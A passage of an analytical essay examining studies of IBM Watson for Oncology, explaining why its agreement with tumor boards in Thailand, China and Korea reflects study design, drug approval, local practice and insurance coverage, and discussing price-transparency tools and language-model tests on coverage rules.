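When both options were acceptable, the panel preferred Watson's about as often as the hospital's. But it rejected only Watson's option more than twice as often as it rejected only the hospital's. Counting both preferences and these rejections, the panel favored the hospital's option in 61 pairs and Watson's in 37.

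Some of the rejections concerned the patient more than the tumor. For a 75-year-old with stage IIB lung cancer, Watson recommended cisplatin and etoposide with radiation, which the panel considered too toxic at that age. In another lung cancer case, the panel objected to the bevacizumab in Watson's regimen because it added a risk of bleeding and cost more than the hospital's choice. A woman with advanced breast cancer had an ECOG performance status of 3, meaning she spent more than half the day in bed or a chair. The panel rejected both Watson's drugs and the hospital's because she could not have tolerated either.

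The test was also easier for Watson than ordinary use would be. The researchers included only cases in which Watson's options were available in Thailand, so recommending a drug unavailable there never counted against it. But the panel defined "acceptable" as consistent with the hospital's own practice, which favored the hospital. IBM funded the study, and several IBM employees were co-authors.

### What agreement leaves open

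When Watson and the doctors agree, both may be wrong. The Bangkok panel rejected the hospital's treatment in 47 of the 147 pairs it reviewed, partly because standards had changed by the time of the review. It did not review the 166 pairs in which the two treatments were identical, and it might have rejected some of those treatments too.

Watson's recommendation can also be better than the doctors' when the two disagree. Some stage II colon cancers have a genetic feature called high microsatellite instability. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which patients with such tumors did not benefit from fluorouracil-based chemotherapy after surgery. Watson recommended only monitoring these patients, while most clinicians, according to the paper, might still prescribe chemotherapy if the patient had other risk factors. Watson's recommendation may have been right, since it would spare these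 patients the side effects, but a concordance study would count the case against Watson.

Oehring and colleagues conclude that hospitals should use such a system only where its recommendations usually match the doctors'. That rule would protect patients from a bad system if the doctors are good, but it would also keep a good system out of the hospitals whose doctors most need correcting.

Shared habits can also produce agreement. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (2019) compared Watson with three breast cancer experts, one of whom had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Her choices matched Watson's "recommended" options in 84% of cases, and the others' in 75%. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.1), but it is what one would expect if agreement partly measures how closely a doctor's training resembles that of the doctors who trained Watson.

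Researchers often drop the cases that Watson doesn't support. One Chinese lung cancer study in the meta-analysis started with 182 patients, removed 33 for this reason and reported concordance of 65.8% among the other 149. The concordant cases make up about 54% of all 182. A hospital deciding whether to pay for Watson needs to know how many of its patients would get any advice. Still, it would be harsh to call the 33 cases errors, since giving no recommendation is safer than giving an unreliable one.

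If Watson always agreed with good doctors, it wouldn't change any of their patients' treatment. Vincent The, of a Dutch company that was helping IBM introduce Watson in the Netherlands, told STAT that his company cared less about agreement with doctors than about "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking". Oehring and colleagues describe an experiment in which ten oncologists chose treatments for breast cancer patients before and after seeing Watson's options, and changed 5% of their decisions. Those changes could matter a great deal if they were improvements, but the 5% figure doesn't show whether they were.

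Even if Watson only agreed with doctors, it could still save them time. In Bengaluru, people took an average of 20 minutes to gather and analyze the data for a case at first, and about 12 with practice, while Watson took a median of 40 seconds. Somashekhar told Scientific American that for every case the tumor board discusses, there are five it has no time for. If Watson gave those five patients the advice the board would have given, they might get better care. To test that, researchers would have to study these patients, who may differ from the ones the board discusses, and find out whether their doctors chose different treatments with Watson's help.

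People inside IBM knew about these weaknesses. According to STAT, Norden described the concordance studies in a 2017 presentation as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He added that sophisticated customers would want solid evidence that Watson improved compliance with guidelines, lowered costs or raised the quality of care, and that the current system was unlikely to do any of these. Norden also co-authored the Bengaluru paper. According to Scientific American, as of September 2017 all but one of the studies of Watson for Oncology had IBM staff among their authors, came from a paying customer, or both.

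### Longer survival in Qingdao

The strongest evidence that Watson's advice might help patients live longer comes from the Affiliated Hospital of Qingdao University in China. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) is a retrospective study of 235 patients with gastric cancer. Two senior physicians who did not know which treatments the patients had received entered the cases into Watson. The actual treatment matched Watson's advice in 128 cases (54.5%), counting both grades. Mean survival was 30.0 months in this group and 16.4 months among the other 107 patients.

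The researchers also calculated a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which two groups die. A ratio of 1 means no difference. After adjustment for cancer stage and two features of the tumor, the ratio was 0.374, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.220 to 0.634. In other words, patients whose treatment was concordant died at little more than a third of the rate of the others. (The abstract gives 0.312 as the adjusted figure, but the table shows that this is the ratio before adjustment.)

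A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the doctors had chosen all the treatments before anybody consulted Watson, so its advice did not cause the gap. At most, the study could show that treatments on Watson's list worked better than the alternatives, and only if the two groups were otherwise alike.

The two groups differed in how far the cancer had advanced. In the concordant group, 21% of patients had stage I or II cancer and 38% had the most extensive spread to the lymph nodes, compared with 8% and 52% in the other group. Tian and colleagues report no significant differences between the groups, but with 235 patients, a difference that isn't statistically significant can still distort a comparison of survival.

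Adjusting for stage removes only part of this problem, because it sorts patients into just four stages, and two people with stage III cancer can have very different prospects. The survival gap was significant within stages II and III but not within stage IV. The stage II comparison included only 23 patients, 6 of whom received discordant treatment.

Doctors also choose treatments according to how ill the patient is, so an unusual treatment can signal a poor outlook. Six patients in the discordant group took apatinib, which is supported by evidence in metastatic gastric cancer that has already resisted two lines of treatment. Two others had heated chemotherapy pumped into the abdomen, which the hospital used for some advanced cases. In the concordant group, 91 of the 128 patients had surgery, either immediately or after drug treatment. Surgeons generally operate on patients who are fit enough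 and whose tumors might be removable.

Slightly more patients in the concordant group had a poor performance status, which should have shortened the group's survival. But fewer patients in that group were underweight (9% against 16%) or had coronary heart disease (16% against 23%). The final model included none of these factors, so differences in fitness could have biased the result in either direction.

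Another reason for doubt is that 55 of the 107 patients in the discordant group took SOX, a combination of S-1 and oxaliplatin that is common in China. Watson did not list SOX, so these cases counted as disagreements. Tian and colleagues describe it as a reasonable alternative to capecitabine plus oxaliplatin, and cite research that found it similarly safe and effective. If that is right, taking SOX is unlikely to explain why patients in this group died so much sooner.

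Adding SOX to Watson's list would raise concordance from 54.5% to 77.9%. The 55 patients would move to the concordant group, but their treatment and survival would be the same as before. The survival gap would probably change too, but Tian and colleagues don't report survival for these patients separately, so the size of the change can't be worked out from the paper. A measure of benefit that depends on which regimens IBM had entered by a certain date doesn't reliably show what Watson does for patients.

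A second Chinese study, *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020), found a similar pattern among 175 patients in Wenzhou. Treatment was concordant for 66.9% of them, and the others died at 2.8 times the rate. Concordance was again highest for early cancers, at 87.5% in stage I compared with 47.1% in stage IV. Mao and colleagues suggest that some patients with advanced disease may have given up treatment or chosen a cheaper one because they could not afford more. Poverty can also shorten life in other ways, so a difference in survival between richer and poorer patients may not come from the drugs.

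### A hospital without cancer specialists

Nan Chen, who managed the Bangkok hospital's Watson program, told Scientific American that his doctors saw little point in adding local treatments to the software just to have it recommend the same treatments back to them. He thought the modified version was far more useful at UB Songdo, the Mongolian hospital where doctors almost always followed Watson's recommendations.

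The Mongolian doctors saw Watson's advice before deciding and followed it almost every time, so their compliance is not evidence that the advice was accurate. They would have followed poor advice just as often, as long as they trusted it. In a concordance study, doctors decide without seeing Watson's advice, so a match at least means that two separate opinions agreed.

An experiment with less experienced oncologists has the same limitation. According to Oehring and colleagues, they chose a treatment Watson graded "recommended" or "for consideration" in 75.5% of breast cancer cases, and in 95.3% once they had access to Watson and a database of how other patients had fared. They changed 39% of their decisions. Watson clearly influences less experienced oncologists more than experts, but the experiment used Watson's own grades as the standard, so it doesn't show that the new choices were better.

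The Bangkok results give a rough estimate of when following Watson would improve treatment. The panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 of 313 pairs (24%) and the hospital's own treatment unacceptable in 47 (15%). Specialists like those in Bangkok would therefore have done worse by always following Watson. Generalists would do better by always following it if more than 24% of their own choices were unacceptable. That seems likely for doctors with little or no cancer training, and it is the best argument for Watson at a hospital like UB Songdo.

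But the 24% may be too low for Mongolia. It comes from cases at a large private hospital in Thailand in which the patient could get Watson's option. It also counts every unacceptable choice equally, although an outdated regimen may do little harm and a drug that causes severe bleeding can kill.

A generalist without Watson might also have sent the patient to a specialist elsewhere, or treated only the symptoms. With Watson, the same doctor might give toxic chemotherapy but lack the experience to manage its side effects. Without figures on what happened to the patients at UB Songdo, nobody can tell whether Watson left them better or worse off.

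## Medical history and insurance: gastric cancer patients in a Korean hospital

Concordance studies count how often doctors and Watson disagreed, but few explain each disagreement. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) explains each disagreement in the cases of 65 patients with advanced gastric cancer. All were patients in 2016 and 2017 at Gachon University Gil Medical Center, which also ran the Korean colorectal study and was the first hospital in the country to adopt Watson.

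The tumor board chose a treatment that Watson graded "recommended" for 27 patients (41.5%), one graded "for consideration" for 30, and one graded "not recommended" or not listed for 8. So in 30 of the 38 cases without a match, the disagreement was about which acceptable treatment was best.

The paper gives two accounts of the order of events. In one, the board had already chosen the treatments when the hospital entered the cases into Watson. In the other, the board decided after seeing Watson's options. If the second account is right, the doctors knew what they were turning down, and their reasons are better evidence than reasons reconstructed afterwards. Either way, the paper does not compare survival between the two groups, so it can't show whether the board's choices were better than Watson's.

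### Reasons for the 38 disagreements

Choi and colleagues sort the 38 patients into categories, some of which mix several causes, so the last column below draws on the paper's discussion as well as its table. FOLFOX combines fluorouracil, folinic acid and oxaliplatin, and DCF combines docetaxel, cisplatin and fluorouracil. S-1 is an oral chemotherapy drug.

| Patients | Watson's "recommended" option | Outcome at the hospital | Likely reason |
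|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ramucirumab and paclitaxel | FOLFOX | Good response to FOLFOX before |
| 1 | Ramucirumab and paclitaxel | Palliative radiation | A single metastasis, in bone |
| 4 (younger, in good condition) | Chemotherapy with radiation after surgery | S-1 alone | Local practice |
| 9 (older, or with a complex history) | Chemotherapy with radiation after surgery | S-1 alone | Local practice, age or other illness |
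| 6 | Capecitabine and oxaliplatin after surgery | S-1 alone | Doctors' preference |
| 11 (metastatic) | Modified DCF, or FOLFOX | Cisplatin with capecitabine or fluorouracil | Local practice or insurance |
| 3 | Not stated | Patient wanted to join a clinical trial | Patient's choice |
| 3 | A biologic drug | Patient refused the drug | No insurance coverage |

The first patient's cancer had come back and spread to the lymph nodes. When cancer returns, doctors often change drugs, because the tumor may have become resistant to the old ones. But FOLFOX had worked well for this patient, so the board chose it again. Choi and colleagues conclude that Watson didn't take the medical history into account, although they also list earlier treatment among the facts Watson used. Perhaps it took into account which drugs the patient had received, but not how well they had worked.

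The second patient's cancer had also returned, with a single metastasis in a bone. Watson recommended the same two drugs, ramucirumab and paclitaxel, which can cause side effects throughout the body. The board chose radiation, which can relieve pain from one spot with much less effect on the rest of the body. The paper classes this case as medical history too, but the disagreement may have been about the goal of treatment. The drugs act on the whole body, so they might hold back cancer that scans had not yet found, while radiation would treat only the known metastasis.

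Watson recommended chemotherapy with radiation for the nine older or sicker patients after their operations, but the board gave them S-1 alone, a gentler single-drug treatment. The board also gave S-1 alone to four younger patients in good condition, for whom Watson had recommended the same chemotherapy with radiation. Korean hospitals generally used chemotherapy without radiation after this operation, so the nine would probably have received S-1 even if they had been fit. Their age and illnesses may have been a further reason for the board's choice, but their treatment is not clear evidence that the software ignored frailty.

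For another six patients, Watson recommended capecitabine and oxaliplatin, and the board again chose S-1. According to the paper, Korean practice allowed either treatment after surgery for stage II or III cancer. Loading Korean guidelines into Watson would have put both on the list, but the doctors would still have had to choose between them.

Only 18 of the 38 disagreements had one clear cause. Of these, two came from facts about the patient, ten from the doctors' usual practice or preference, three from the wish to join a trial and three from an uninsured drug. The other 20 could have had more than one cause.

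Each cause needs a different remedy. A longer form could record how well FOLFOX had worked, and local guidelines could add a missing regimen. But somebody has to ask each patient about joining a trial, because no guideline contains an individual's wishes.

As with SOX in Qingdao, adding local regimens would raise concordance but wouldn't show that they were better. Choi and colleagues note that gastric cancer patients survive longer in South Korea than in Western countries, which gave the board some reason to trust its own methods. But earlier detection could also explain the longer survival, so the comparison doesn't show that S-1 alone works better than chemotherapy with radiation.

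### Frailer patients in Daegu

The Gachon study left out patients with a performance status above 2, so it provides little evidence about the people for whom standard cancer treatment is most dangerous. *The Fidelity of Artificial Intelligence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Park and Chae, 2023) included such patients. It compared Watson with a tumor board in Daegu for 322 people with gastric cancer and found 42 disagreements when both grades were counted as agreement.

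Local practice accounted for most of these disagreements. In 26 cases, all stage IV, the board chose S-1 with cisplatin, a common combination in Korea and Japan that Watson did not offer. For another five patients, who had stage I cancer, Watson recommended chemotherapy after surgery. The board saw little benefit in it because the patients were over 65 and their surgeons had already removed the lymph nodes more extensively than is usual in the West.

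In the middle stages, frailty was the clearer reason the board disagreed with Watson. Watson recommended chemotherapy for four stage II patients with a performance status of 3, but the board chose to monitor them. The group's other illnesses included dementia, chronic kidney disease and heart failure. An 82-year-old got S-1 instead of FOLFOX, partly to avoid frequent hospital stays.

Park and Chae say that Watson could not understand the patient as a whole. But it did use age and performance status, so missing data can't fully explain its advice. A system can take a fact as input and still give it less weight than doctors do.

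### What Korean insurance paid for

South Korea's compulsory national insurance covered 97.1% of the population in 2020. Cancer patients pay 5% of their cancer care costs for five years after diagnosis, according to *Chief complaints of patients with cancer who visit the emergency department*. The government reduced their share from 30% to 10% in 2005 and to 5% in 2009, according to *The impact of expanding health insurance coverage for anti‐cancer drugs*.

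That protection does not extend to drugs the insurer excludes. Since 2007 South Korea has had a national formulary, a list of the drugs its insurance pays for. *Improving Patient Access to New Drugs in South Korea* reports that a government agency, the Health Insurance Review & Assessment Service (HIRA), evaluates whether a new drug is cost-effective, and the insurer makes a financial agreement with the manufacturer. Doctors may still prescribe unlisted drugs, which *Introduction of managed entry agreements in Korea* calls a long-standing common practice, but the patient then has to pay the full price. At a hypothetical price of $2,000 for a month of treatment, a cancer patient would pay $100 with coverage and $2,000 without it.

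The Gachon table lists insurance as the reason for only three disagreements, all involving patients who refused a biologic drug for financial reasons. The paper's discussion describes a much broader effect, with the board not recommending some of Watson's regimens because the national insurance didn't cover them. Its example is a 72-year-old man with recurrent cancer and a history of cardiovascular disease, for whom Watson recommended carboplatin with paclitaxel, irinotecan or docetaxel. The insurance covered none of the three combinations. It is unclear which row of the table he belongs in.

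The table describes the 11 patients with metastatic cancer as positive for HER2, a protein that some tumors produce in excess and that the drug trastuzumab targets. But the paper's baseline table lists only 9 HER2-positive patients in the whole study, and only 5 of those were among the 38 disagreements. According to the discussion, Watson recommended trastuzumab in combinations that the insurance did not cover, but the table that labels these 11 patients HER2-positive lists no trastuzumab for them, from either Watson or the board. One possible explanation is that the label is wrong and many of the 11 were HER2-negative.

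Insurance therefore explains at least 3 of the 38 disagreements. If it also explains all 11 metastatic cases, the total is 14, or 37%. The higher figure is plausible because a count of refusals leaves out patients whose doctors never offered them the uncovered drug.

Coverage also depended on which drugs were combined. Korean doctors routinely prescribed S-1, but according to Choi and colleagues the insurance did not pay for S-1 with trastuzumab. A decision support system that checked only whether each drug was on the formulary could still recommend a regimen the patient would have to pay for. To avoid this, the system would need the insurer's rules on combinations, cancer stage and earlier treatment, and somebody would have to keep them up to date.

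### A trial of showing doctors the price

American hospitals have tried a simpler approach, a real-time prescription benefit tool that shows the doctor what a drug will cost this patient and suggests cheaper alternatives while the doctor is writing the prescription. In *Effects of real-time prescription benefit recommendations on patient out-of-pocket costs*, Desai, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested one in a large New York health system. They randomly assigned medical practices, rather than individual patients, to use the tool or work without it from January to July 2021.

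The tool could suggest a different drug, a longer supply or another pharmacy. It calculated the price from the patient's insurance, including the deductible, and offered up to three alternatives. To limit interruptions, it appeared only if the original prescription would cost the patient at least $5 and an alternative would save at least 10 cents a day. Doctors could keep their first choice. In the comparison practices, the software evaluated prescriptions but showed the doctors nothing, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of prescription in both groups.

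Patients paid an average of $39.90 for a 30-day supply in the practices with the tool and $67.80 in the others. This 41% gap overstates the effect, because the groups had different mixes of medical specialties and therefore prescribed different drugs. After adjustment, the tool reduced costs by 11.2% (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 15.7%). The reduction was 38.9% in the most expensive drug classes.

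A lower price helps only if the patient gets the drug. Ying, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Availability and Prescription Medication Fill Rates*, extended the same trial to the end of 2021 and counted how many prescriptions patients filled. Overall, the tool made almost no difference, with 55% filled in one group and 54% in the other. In the most expensive drug classes, however, patients filled 49% of prescriptions with the tool and 33% without it, an adjusted difference of 14.5 percentage points. For these drugs, the gain was largest in the lowest-income areas, where patients filled 49% with the tool and 27% without it.

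One would expect this pattern if price had been the obstacle. A patient who can easily afford a $10 prescription gains little from a $6 one, while someone facing a bill of several hundred dollars may go without the drug unless there is a cheaper option. But Ying and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial and tested several subgroups, which makes a chance finding more likely. They call the subgroup results exploratory.

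The tool also had few opportunities to help. In the original analysis, only 4.2% of 867,757 prescriptions had an alternative it could recommend. In the longer follow-up, about two-thirds of prescriptions had no cheaper alternative, and another 22% were for patients whose insurance details did not link to the system. Neither analysis measured whether patients became healthier.

Cancer treatment would be a harder test of the tool, which suggests drugs that the patient's pharmacy benefit manager (the company that administers drug coverage) considers clinically equivalent. An uncovered cancer drug may have no equivalent, so the doctor and patient have to decide whether a possible gain in survival is worth the price. Showing the price would inform that decision, but a trial of cheaper equivalents can't measure how well patients would make it.

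These tools are now common in the United States. Medicare has required its drug plans to support them since 2021, but Klebanoff, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Adoption Among US Hospitals* that hospitals don't have to use them. Sloan (2025) reports in *Improving Access to Care Through Out-of-Pocket Price Transparency Policy* that clinicians at a third of US health care organizations still had no access to one.

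### Teaching AI the coverage rules

Language models could apply more complicated coverage rules than a price tool does, if they have the right rules. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian medical rules. The models scored lowest on questions about which drugs the government subsidizes and on what conditions, answering 56% correctly on average. The model with the highest overall score answered 79% of these questions correctly, compared with at least 92% in every other subject.

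Most mistakes across the whole test happened because the models lacked the correct rule. Of the questions they got wrong at least once, with or without the exact text, they answered 86% correctly when Epstein supplied it. Of the wrong answers Epstein could classify from an early round, two-thirds gave an outdated Australian rule and about a fifth gave another country's. Watson's advice in Korea had a similar weakness, since it reflected American practice.

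Someone has to keep the supplied rules current. Epstein's answer key used an outdated source for one question, so the test initially marked 19 models wrong for giving the current recommendation. A commercial product could make the same mistake if it retrieved last year's policy, but Epstein did not test that.

In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four language models recommend diabetes drugs for 16 invented patients. AI graders scored the advice from 0 to 100, using a checklist for each patient. The advice averaged 6.5 for meeting HIRA's criteria for reimbursement under Korean insurance, and 47.5 when the models had reference documents to consult. Even with the documents, reimbursement scored lower than any of the other six subjects, which included side effects and other diseases.

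The same study shows how an evaluation can miss the problem. Advice written without documents scored an average of 68 on reimbursement when graders had no checklist, compared with 6.5 when they used one. The two scoring methods differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable, and a low checklist score might mean that the advice left out reimbursement, not that it chose an uncovered drug. Still, a grader who doesn't know the coverage rules can't reliably check whether the advice follows them.

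In the United States, even a covered drug may require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve it before paying. In a 2023 survey by the American Medical Association, 94% of doctors said this process delayed care, and 80% said it led patients to abandon recommended treatment. Awan and Raza (2026) cite these figures in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, where they tested whether three language models could write the request letters. They gave each model 45 invented cases but withheld the insurers' criteria because a doctor's software might not have them.

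The letters averaged at least 11.69 out of 12 on a scale that mainly covered medical content and argument. But they consistently left out practical details such as billing codes and how long the approval should last. An insurer could reject or delay a medically convincing letter because of these omissions. No insurer judged the letters, so the scores don't measure how often insurers would approve them.

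Writing the letter is also only one step. Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), in *χ-Bench*, gave AI agents simulated cases that required them to check coverage, gather evidence, submit the request and deal with the insurer's response, including appeals. The best agent completed 29.3% of these tasks, even with a handbook of 1,290 documents to consult. The models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may do better. But a system that finds the right drug and mishandles the request can leave the patient without it.

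*From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) describes software that finds the relevant passages of an insurer's policy and turns them into explicit rules, so that a human reviewer can see which condition a patient fails to meet. This is more useful than just "not covered", because the doctor may be able to supply a missing test result or show that the insurer misread the record.

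### Showing the uncovered option

A system that recommends only covered treatments could hide a better one. The patient might have been able to get that treatment by appealing the coverage decision, joining a clinical trial, getting help from the manufacturer or paying for it. If the software leaves the drug off the list, the patient and a less experienced doctor may never learn of it. The danger is greater when the organization that pays for the drugs also chooses the alternatives, as the benefit managers did in the New York trial, because it can save money by calling two unequal drugs equivalent.

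Predictions about coverage can have a similar effect. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), a collection of American coverage rules and past decisions for training AI, warns against relying blindly on such predictions. It suggests that software could tell people who desperately need coverage to ignore the prediction and seek help from a human expert. A patient with a 20% chance of winning an appeal for coverage of a drug will probably lose, but may still have good reason to try if the drug could add years of life.

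To avoid hiding anything, the software could list the treatment with the best medical evidence, label it as not covered by the patient's insurance, and show the best covered treatment beside it, with both prices. The medical grade should stay separate from the coverage label. If Watson had marked a drug yellow because Korean insurance excluded it, a doctor could not have told whether the problem was the evidence or the coverage.

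Existing tools do part of this. The New York doctors saw cheaper alternatives but could keep their original order. *Price transparency at the point of prescribing with real-time prescription benefits* (Fitts, Teare and Nelson, 2024) describes a similar tool at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that also alerts doctors when a drug needs prior authorization. In a separate study covered by The Hospitalist, doctors who saw the prices changed one in six orders when the patient could save $20 or more. They kept the rest, so seeing a cheaper option did not force them to choose it.

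Showing both options takes time, and some patients will find it painful to learn about a drug they can't afford. A doctor can first ask how much a patient wants to know about treatments that insurance won't cover. The three patients at Gachon who refused a biologic drug at least had the chance to decide for themselves. If the software or the tumor board had removed the drug from the list beforehand, they wouldn't have had that choice, though the hospital would have recorded three fewer disagreements.

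## Drug approval, cost and residence: cancer patients in China

The Korean patients who refused an uninsured drug could have bought it with enough money, but even a rich patient may be unable to get a drug that the country's regulator has not approved. Watson for Oncology gave its top grade to some drugs that Chinese doctors could not yet obtain and left out others that they routinely prescribed.

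### Drugs approved in only one country

*Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* covers 165 patients admitted to Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing between September 2014 and March 2018. All had advanced non-small cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer. A physician who didn't know which treatments they had received later entered their cases into Watson. Watson gave the actual treatment one of its two acceptable grades in 121 cases, or 73.3%.

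Two drugs account for 28 of the 44 disagreements. Eighteen patients took icotinib, which blocks EGFR, a protein that drives some lung tumors when its gene is mutated. Ten received nedaplatin, a chemotherapy drug derived from cisplatin. Chinese regulators had approved both drugs and Chinese guidelines supported them, but the American FDA had approved neither, so Watson did not list them. The researchers replaced each drug with a similar one that Watson did list, counting icotinib as gefitinib and nedaplatin as cisplatin. Agreement rose to 149 of 165 cases, or 90.3%. (The paper's discussion gives 16 patients on icotinib, but the 90.3% only works with 18.)

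This calculation assumes that the drugs are interchangeable. The researchers cite studies in which icotinib worked as well as similar drugs and nedaplatin was less toxic than cisplatin. If those studies are right, the 28 patients lost nothing when their doctors chose drugs that weren't on Watson's list, much like the Qingdao patients whose regimen Watson didn't include.

The opposite problem barely affects the 73.3%. Only 5 of the 165 patients received a treatment that Watson graded "recommended". For metastatic cancer, Watson favored immunotherapies such as pembrolizumab and nivolumab, which help the immune system attack the tumor. American regulators approved the first such drugs in 2014, but China had not yet approved them when the hospital treated these patients. Their doctors used chemotherapy, which Watson graded "for consideration". For patients with an EGFR mutation, the only first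 treatment Watson recommended was osimertinib. At the time of the paper, insurance in China covered it only in some provinces, and only if the tumor also had the T790M mutation.

In the other 116 matching cases, the doctors had given a treatment that Watson rated as acceptable but not as its first choice, which was often a drug they could not prescribe. The study counts all of these cases as agreement. A hospital that looked only at the 73.3% agreement rate would not learn how often doctors could not prescribe Watson's first choice.

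Some of this mismatch comes from when the patients were treated rather than where. The researchers used a May 2019 version of Watson to judge treatments that began up to five years earlier. An American patient admitted in 2014 would probably have received chemotherapy too. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed Watson's advice from the time each patient was treated, but Watson only reached China in 2017.

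The remaining disagreements were mostly about how much treatment a patient could stand. Nine patients received one chemotherapy drug instead of the two Watson recommended. Some patients on a single drug were around 80 and still fairly active, but their doctors thought their organs were too weak for the platinum drugs in the usual combination. A 54-year-old woman whose lungs had not recovered from severe pneumonia could not have survived the usual surgery for her stage of cancer. The paper describes her as a case Watson did not support but also seems to count her as a disagreement, so the rate of agreement on supported cases may be somewhat higher than reported.

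*Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a lung cancer study from Changsha in southern China, similarly estimated that agreement in 149 cases would have risen from 65.8% to 93% if Watson had accepted two Chinese practices. Seven of the 51 disagreements were about drug approval and involved icotinib or Endostar, a Chinese drug that the doctors used in place of bevacizumab. In 34 others, Watson recommended chemotherapy and radiation at the same time, while the doctors gave one after the other.

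Liu and colleagues explain that Chinese patients usually have a weaker physique than Western patients and often cannot tolerate both treatments at once. They add in the abstract that the Chinese treatments "led to excellent outcomes", but the results include no survival figures or comparison of the two schedules. Some of the 34 patients may well have been too frail for the combined treatment. Doctors may have given others the gentler schedule out of habit. If the combined treatment would have helped those patients more, Watson's differing recommendation was correct.

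### Urban and rural patients

*Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Real Clinical Practice* (Zou, Tang and colleagues, 2020) compared Watson's advice with the treatment of 246 cervical cancer patients at the same Changsha hospital. The two agreed in 179 cases (72.8%). Agreement was 96.3% for patients with an urban registered residence and 61.2% for those with a rural one. It was 86.2% for patients aged 45 or younger and 38.5% for those aged 65 or older.

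Two senior oncologists went back over the 67 disagreements and gave reasons for them:

| Treatment the patient received | Patients | Watson's advice | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nedaplatin instead of cisplatin | 28 | Cisplatin | Nausea and other gut side effects of cisplatin |
| No bevacizumab | 18 | Bevacizumab, routinely for stage IV | Insurance did not pay for it in cervical cancer |
| Surgery | 13 | Chemotherapy with radiation only | Preference for surgery |
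| Chemotherapy before or after the main treatment | 6 | Not offered | Missing from Watson |
| Immunotherapy | 2 | Not offered | Missing from Watson |

The paper's text gives 31 patients for nedaplatin, but its table gives 28. The table is more likely to be right, because its figures add up to 67 and the text's add up to 70. The last row shows the opposite of the situation in Beijing, because two patients in Changsha received pembrolizumab, which Watson did not yet offer for cervical cancer.

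Treatment conflicted with Watson's advice for 64 of the 165 rural patients but only 3 of the 81 urban ones. At least 15 of the 18 patients who went without bevacizumab were therefore rural, as were at least 25 of the 28 who received nedaplatin.

Cost is the obvious explanation for bevacizumab, since rural incomes in China are lower on average and a family may not be able to afford a drug that insurance excludes. Cost explains nedaplatin less well. If patients switched because cisplatin made them sick, living in a village should not by itself have made much difference. The rural patients may have been older or frailer, or their doctors may have chosen drugs for them differently.

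Registered residence records where a household is officially based, so a migrant who has worked in Changsha for years may still count as rural. It could also stand for differences in income, insurance, schooling, general health and how early a doctor finds the cancer. Distance may matter too, because radiation usually means treatment on most weekdays for several weeks, and a woman who lives hours away may prefer one operation. Some of the 13 surgery cases could reflect this preference, but the reasons came from oncologists reviewing the files, and the paper doesn't report what the women said.

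Age and residence also overlap. Of the 32 disagreements among patients aged 65 or older, at least 29 involved rural patients. Zou and colleagues don't report how many older urban patients the study included. If there were many, nearly all of them must have received treatment that Watson accepted, and old age alone would not explain the low rate. If there were only a few, nobody could separate the effects of age and residence.

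Their statistical analysis doesn't settle the matter. It gives an odds ratio of 0.64 for rural compared with urban patients. But the odds of agreement were 101 to 64 for rural patients and 78 to 3 for urban ones, which makes the odds ratio about 0.06. The published 0.64 is the rural agreement rate, 61.2%, divided by the urban rate, 96.3%, and most of the paper's other odds ratios match the same calculation. The researchers therefore seem to have examined each characteristic separately, without adjusting for the others.

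All of these patients had also reached one of the largest cancer centers in Hunan province. The study couldn't include women too poor or too ill to travel there, so the gap across the province could be wider. Watson might also be less useful in smaller hospitals, because most of the cases it didn't support in Changsha were recurrent tumors, which Zou and colleagues say are more common at local hospitals.

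### Eleven hospitals' reasons

Other Chinese hospitals reported similar obstacles. Liang, Li and colleagues, in *Reasons for discordance in treatment approaches*, reviewed 11 concordance studies from eight provinces, published in 2017 and 2018. Nine of the studies gave reasons for disagreement, which the reviewers sorted into three groups:

- Formulary restrictions appeared in 77% of the nine studies. They covered treatments that were unavailable and drugs used for purposes the regulator had not approved.
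- Differences in treatment protocol appeared in 33%. An example is giving two treatments one after the other instead of together.
- Physician or patient preference appeared in 22%. This group included the cost of treatment and the practical difficulty of getting it.

These percentages are shares of only nine studies, so 22% is two studies, and they don't show how many patients each reason affected. A study in which one drug was unavailable counts as much as a study in which half the patients could not get what Watson recommended.

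Putting cost under "preference" also hides why patients decline a drug. A woman who can afford bevacizumab but declines it because of the side effects has made a choice about her treatment, while one who declines it because it would bankrupt her family may want the drug very much. Liang and colleagues, several of whom worked for IBM or for Baheal, the company that supplied Watson to the Changsha hospital, recommend that future studies report reasons for disagreement. These reports would be more useful if they counted patients who could not pay separately from those who did not want the treatment.

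### What localization changes

Researchers in Beijing and Changsha concluded that Watson needed localization, which means changing its options to fit local drugs, guidelines and insurance. According to Scientific American, IBM told STAT in 2017 that hospitals could customize the system for treatment practices, drug availability and financial considerations, and that new tools had made this cheaper and faster.

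Localization reliably raises agreement, but the increase can come from correcting an omission in the software or from adjusting the software to a gap in patients' insurance. If IBM had added nedaplatin to Watson's options for cervical cancer, agreement in the Changsha study would have risen from 72.8% to 84.1%, and a doctor could have seen a gentler alternative to cisplatin. If IBM had instead accepted treatment without bevacizumab wherever insurance didn't cover the drug, agreement would have risen to 80.1%, but 18 patients would still have gone without a drug that Watson included in standard treatment.

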